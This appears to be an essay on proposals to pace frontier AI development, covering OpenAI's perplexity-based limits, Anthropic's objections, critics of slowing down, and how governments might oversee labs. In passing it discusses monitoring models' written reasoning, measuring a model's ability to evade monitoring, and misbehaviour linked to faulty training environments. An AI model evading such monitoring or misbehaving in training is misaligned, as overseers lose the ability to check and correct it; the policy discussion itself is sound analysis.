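On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They say the limits should rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They favour perplexity as the main measure, alongside other tests. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what the models do.

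Pachocki had set out the technical case a week earlier. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results once their log-perplexity fell to about 0.76. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

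How much warning time such a limit would give depends heavily on the pace. At OpenAI's rate of improvement since February 2026, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months. At its earlier rate, it would take almost three years, so anyone who set the limit in 2025 would have thought there was plenty of time to build the monitoring.

Pachocki named no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement.

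The scores of different companies aren't directly comparable either. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the second has a loss of 0.69 and would appear to have crossed the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this if the labs also tested their models on the same text.

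Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. The first is that the measure misses gains from reinforcement learning. The second is that it is easy to game, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, according to the summary in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The third is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

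A limit on training compute would have gaps too. Lawmakers have used 10^26 operations to decide which models to regulate, but IT之家 reports, citing Kaplan's reply, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add general ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are harder to reduce to a single agreed number, but a lab would find it harder to satisfy all of them while racing ahead.

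### The case against slowing down

Slower progress has obvious drawbacks. For example, patients would wait longer for new medicines. Some critics also doubt that pacing would make anyone safer.

The economist Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that halving the pace would only delay an intelligence explosion, from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. He expects that safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began, however much had been done beforehand. He thinks only a complete halt would help, and he doubts that governments could enforce one. Amodei would presumably answer that a delay of two to five years is what he is asking for. Smith's case is strong unless researchers can use that time to learn how to supervise AI that builds AI.

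Narayanan prefers to make society more resilient. If AI can help people make biological weapons, he would tighten controls on the materials they need before considering a pause, which he calls one of the least effective responses. He argues that measures that keep the world out of a dangerous state can also make it more fragile, because if they fail, the danger arrives suddenly and nobody has had practice with milder versions of it. But he could accept some form of pause if a trial showed that AI enabled novices to make smallpox, and if attackers couldn't switch to open models.

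Pacing could create an overhang of its own. If developers stop large training runs for two years while chip factories keep working, they will have several times as much computing power when they start again. That could cause the burst of progress that pacing is meant to prevent. Lifting the limits gradually or limiting chips would reduce this risk, but both require more enforcement than a simple pause.

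The main objection to pacing in American politics is that China would not slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and research. If American labs advanced more slowly, Chinese labs would have less to copy. The article concludes that the United States would lose some of its lead by pacing, but probably not all of it. This is a reason to think the United States could accept modest pacing, but it doesn't support the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants. He agrees that those would probably require a deal with China.

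Even a large lead might not make the US comfortable with pacing. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Chinese officials have shown little enthusiasm for pacing either. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook".

### Preparing without knowing the pace

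Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, take a position between slowing AI down now and doing nothing. They find it plausible but uncertain that labs will automate AI research and that this would be dangerous. They note that shortages of computing power or harder research could keep progress at its current speed. So they recommend "low-regret" policies, which would prepare the government to slow AI down if necessary and do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

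This suits an uneven pace because the government can do the slow part of the work before it knows whether it will need the result. In the worked example, a company that had already spent nine months on its monitoring system would need only three more when a warning came. That is still longer than the one month's notice of a burst, but far better than twelve. Fist and Khan may even understate the urgency, since they cite a seven-month doubling time and METR has since measured progress about twice as fast.

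The best measures to include in plans are those that people support for different reasons. Cotra fears that labs will use AI almost entirely for their own research, so that the rest of the world sees its effects late and all at once. Narayanan expects decades of gradual change, but he strongly supported her idea of showing outsiders how labs use AI internally, including trials of how much it helps their staff and records of which decisions labs leave to it. He also regrets that the US defence research agency DARPA never repeated its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated attackers and defenders competed. Regular contests of this kind would show whether attackers were gaining an advantage, however fast AI was improving.

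Planners can use "low-regret" as an excuse to leave out anything controversial. Creating the power to halt a training run is much less disruptive than using it, but some companies will object to the power itself, and Narayanan warns that governments lose legitimacy when they impose heavy restrictions for speculative risks. How much people would regret a measure therefore depends partly on who might use it later.

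### If AI research still needs large teams

The hard-middle hypothesis would make some of these plans easier. If each advance takes thousands of people and billions of dollars, few organisations can build frontier AI, and governments know which ones they are. A handful of companies can negotiate limits, and teams of evaluators can work inside each of them. Large projects are also hard to keep secret, because employees talk and move to rivals. Employees sometimes sign open letters too, and a company that needs them can't easily ignore their objections.

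That advantage shrinks as AI takes over the work. A lab might then make rapid progress with a small staff, so outsiders could no longer tell from hiring and headcount how much research it was doing. Fewer people would be able to notice a problem or refuse to continue. Fist and Khan note that companies already use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, and faster progress would widen the gap between what those companies have and what everyone else can see.

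Even if all the researchers were software, governments could still count chips and monitor electricity use, as long as frontier research needs data centres. If Steven Byrnes is right that a gaming graphics card will be enough to train a superintelligence, this monitoring would fail, as would nearly every other proposal for pacing AI progress.

If the middle of the curve is slow as well as hard, governments will feel the least urgency during the years when AI projects are easiest to inspect. If it is hard but fast, as the record since 2024 suggests, there may be few such years, since Claude already does a sizeable share of Anthropic's research under supervision. Evaluators who start now can still interview the people who do most of the research. Later they will need access to AI agents' logs and to records of how each lab uses its chips, and companies may be more willing to grant that access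 before the agents take over the research.
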